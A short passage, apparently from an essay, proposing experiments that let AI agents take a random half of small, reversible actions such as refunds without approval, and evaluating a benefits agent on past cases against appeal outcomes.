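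The most convincing evidence would come from an experiment. A company could choose easily reversed actions, such as small refunds, and let agents take a random half of them without approval. It could then compare the errors, complaints and staff hours for each half. Agents make this easier because they can handle thousands of similar cases in a week. A benefits office could not fairly experiment on people's income, but it could run an agent on past cases and compare its decisions with those upheld on appeal.
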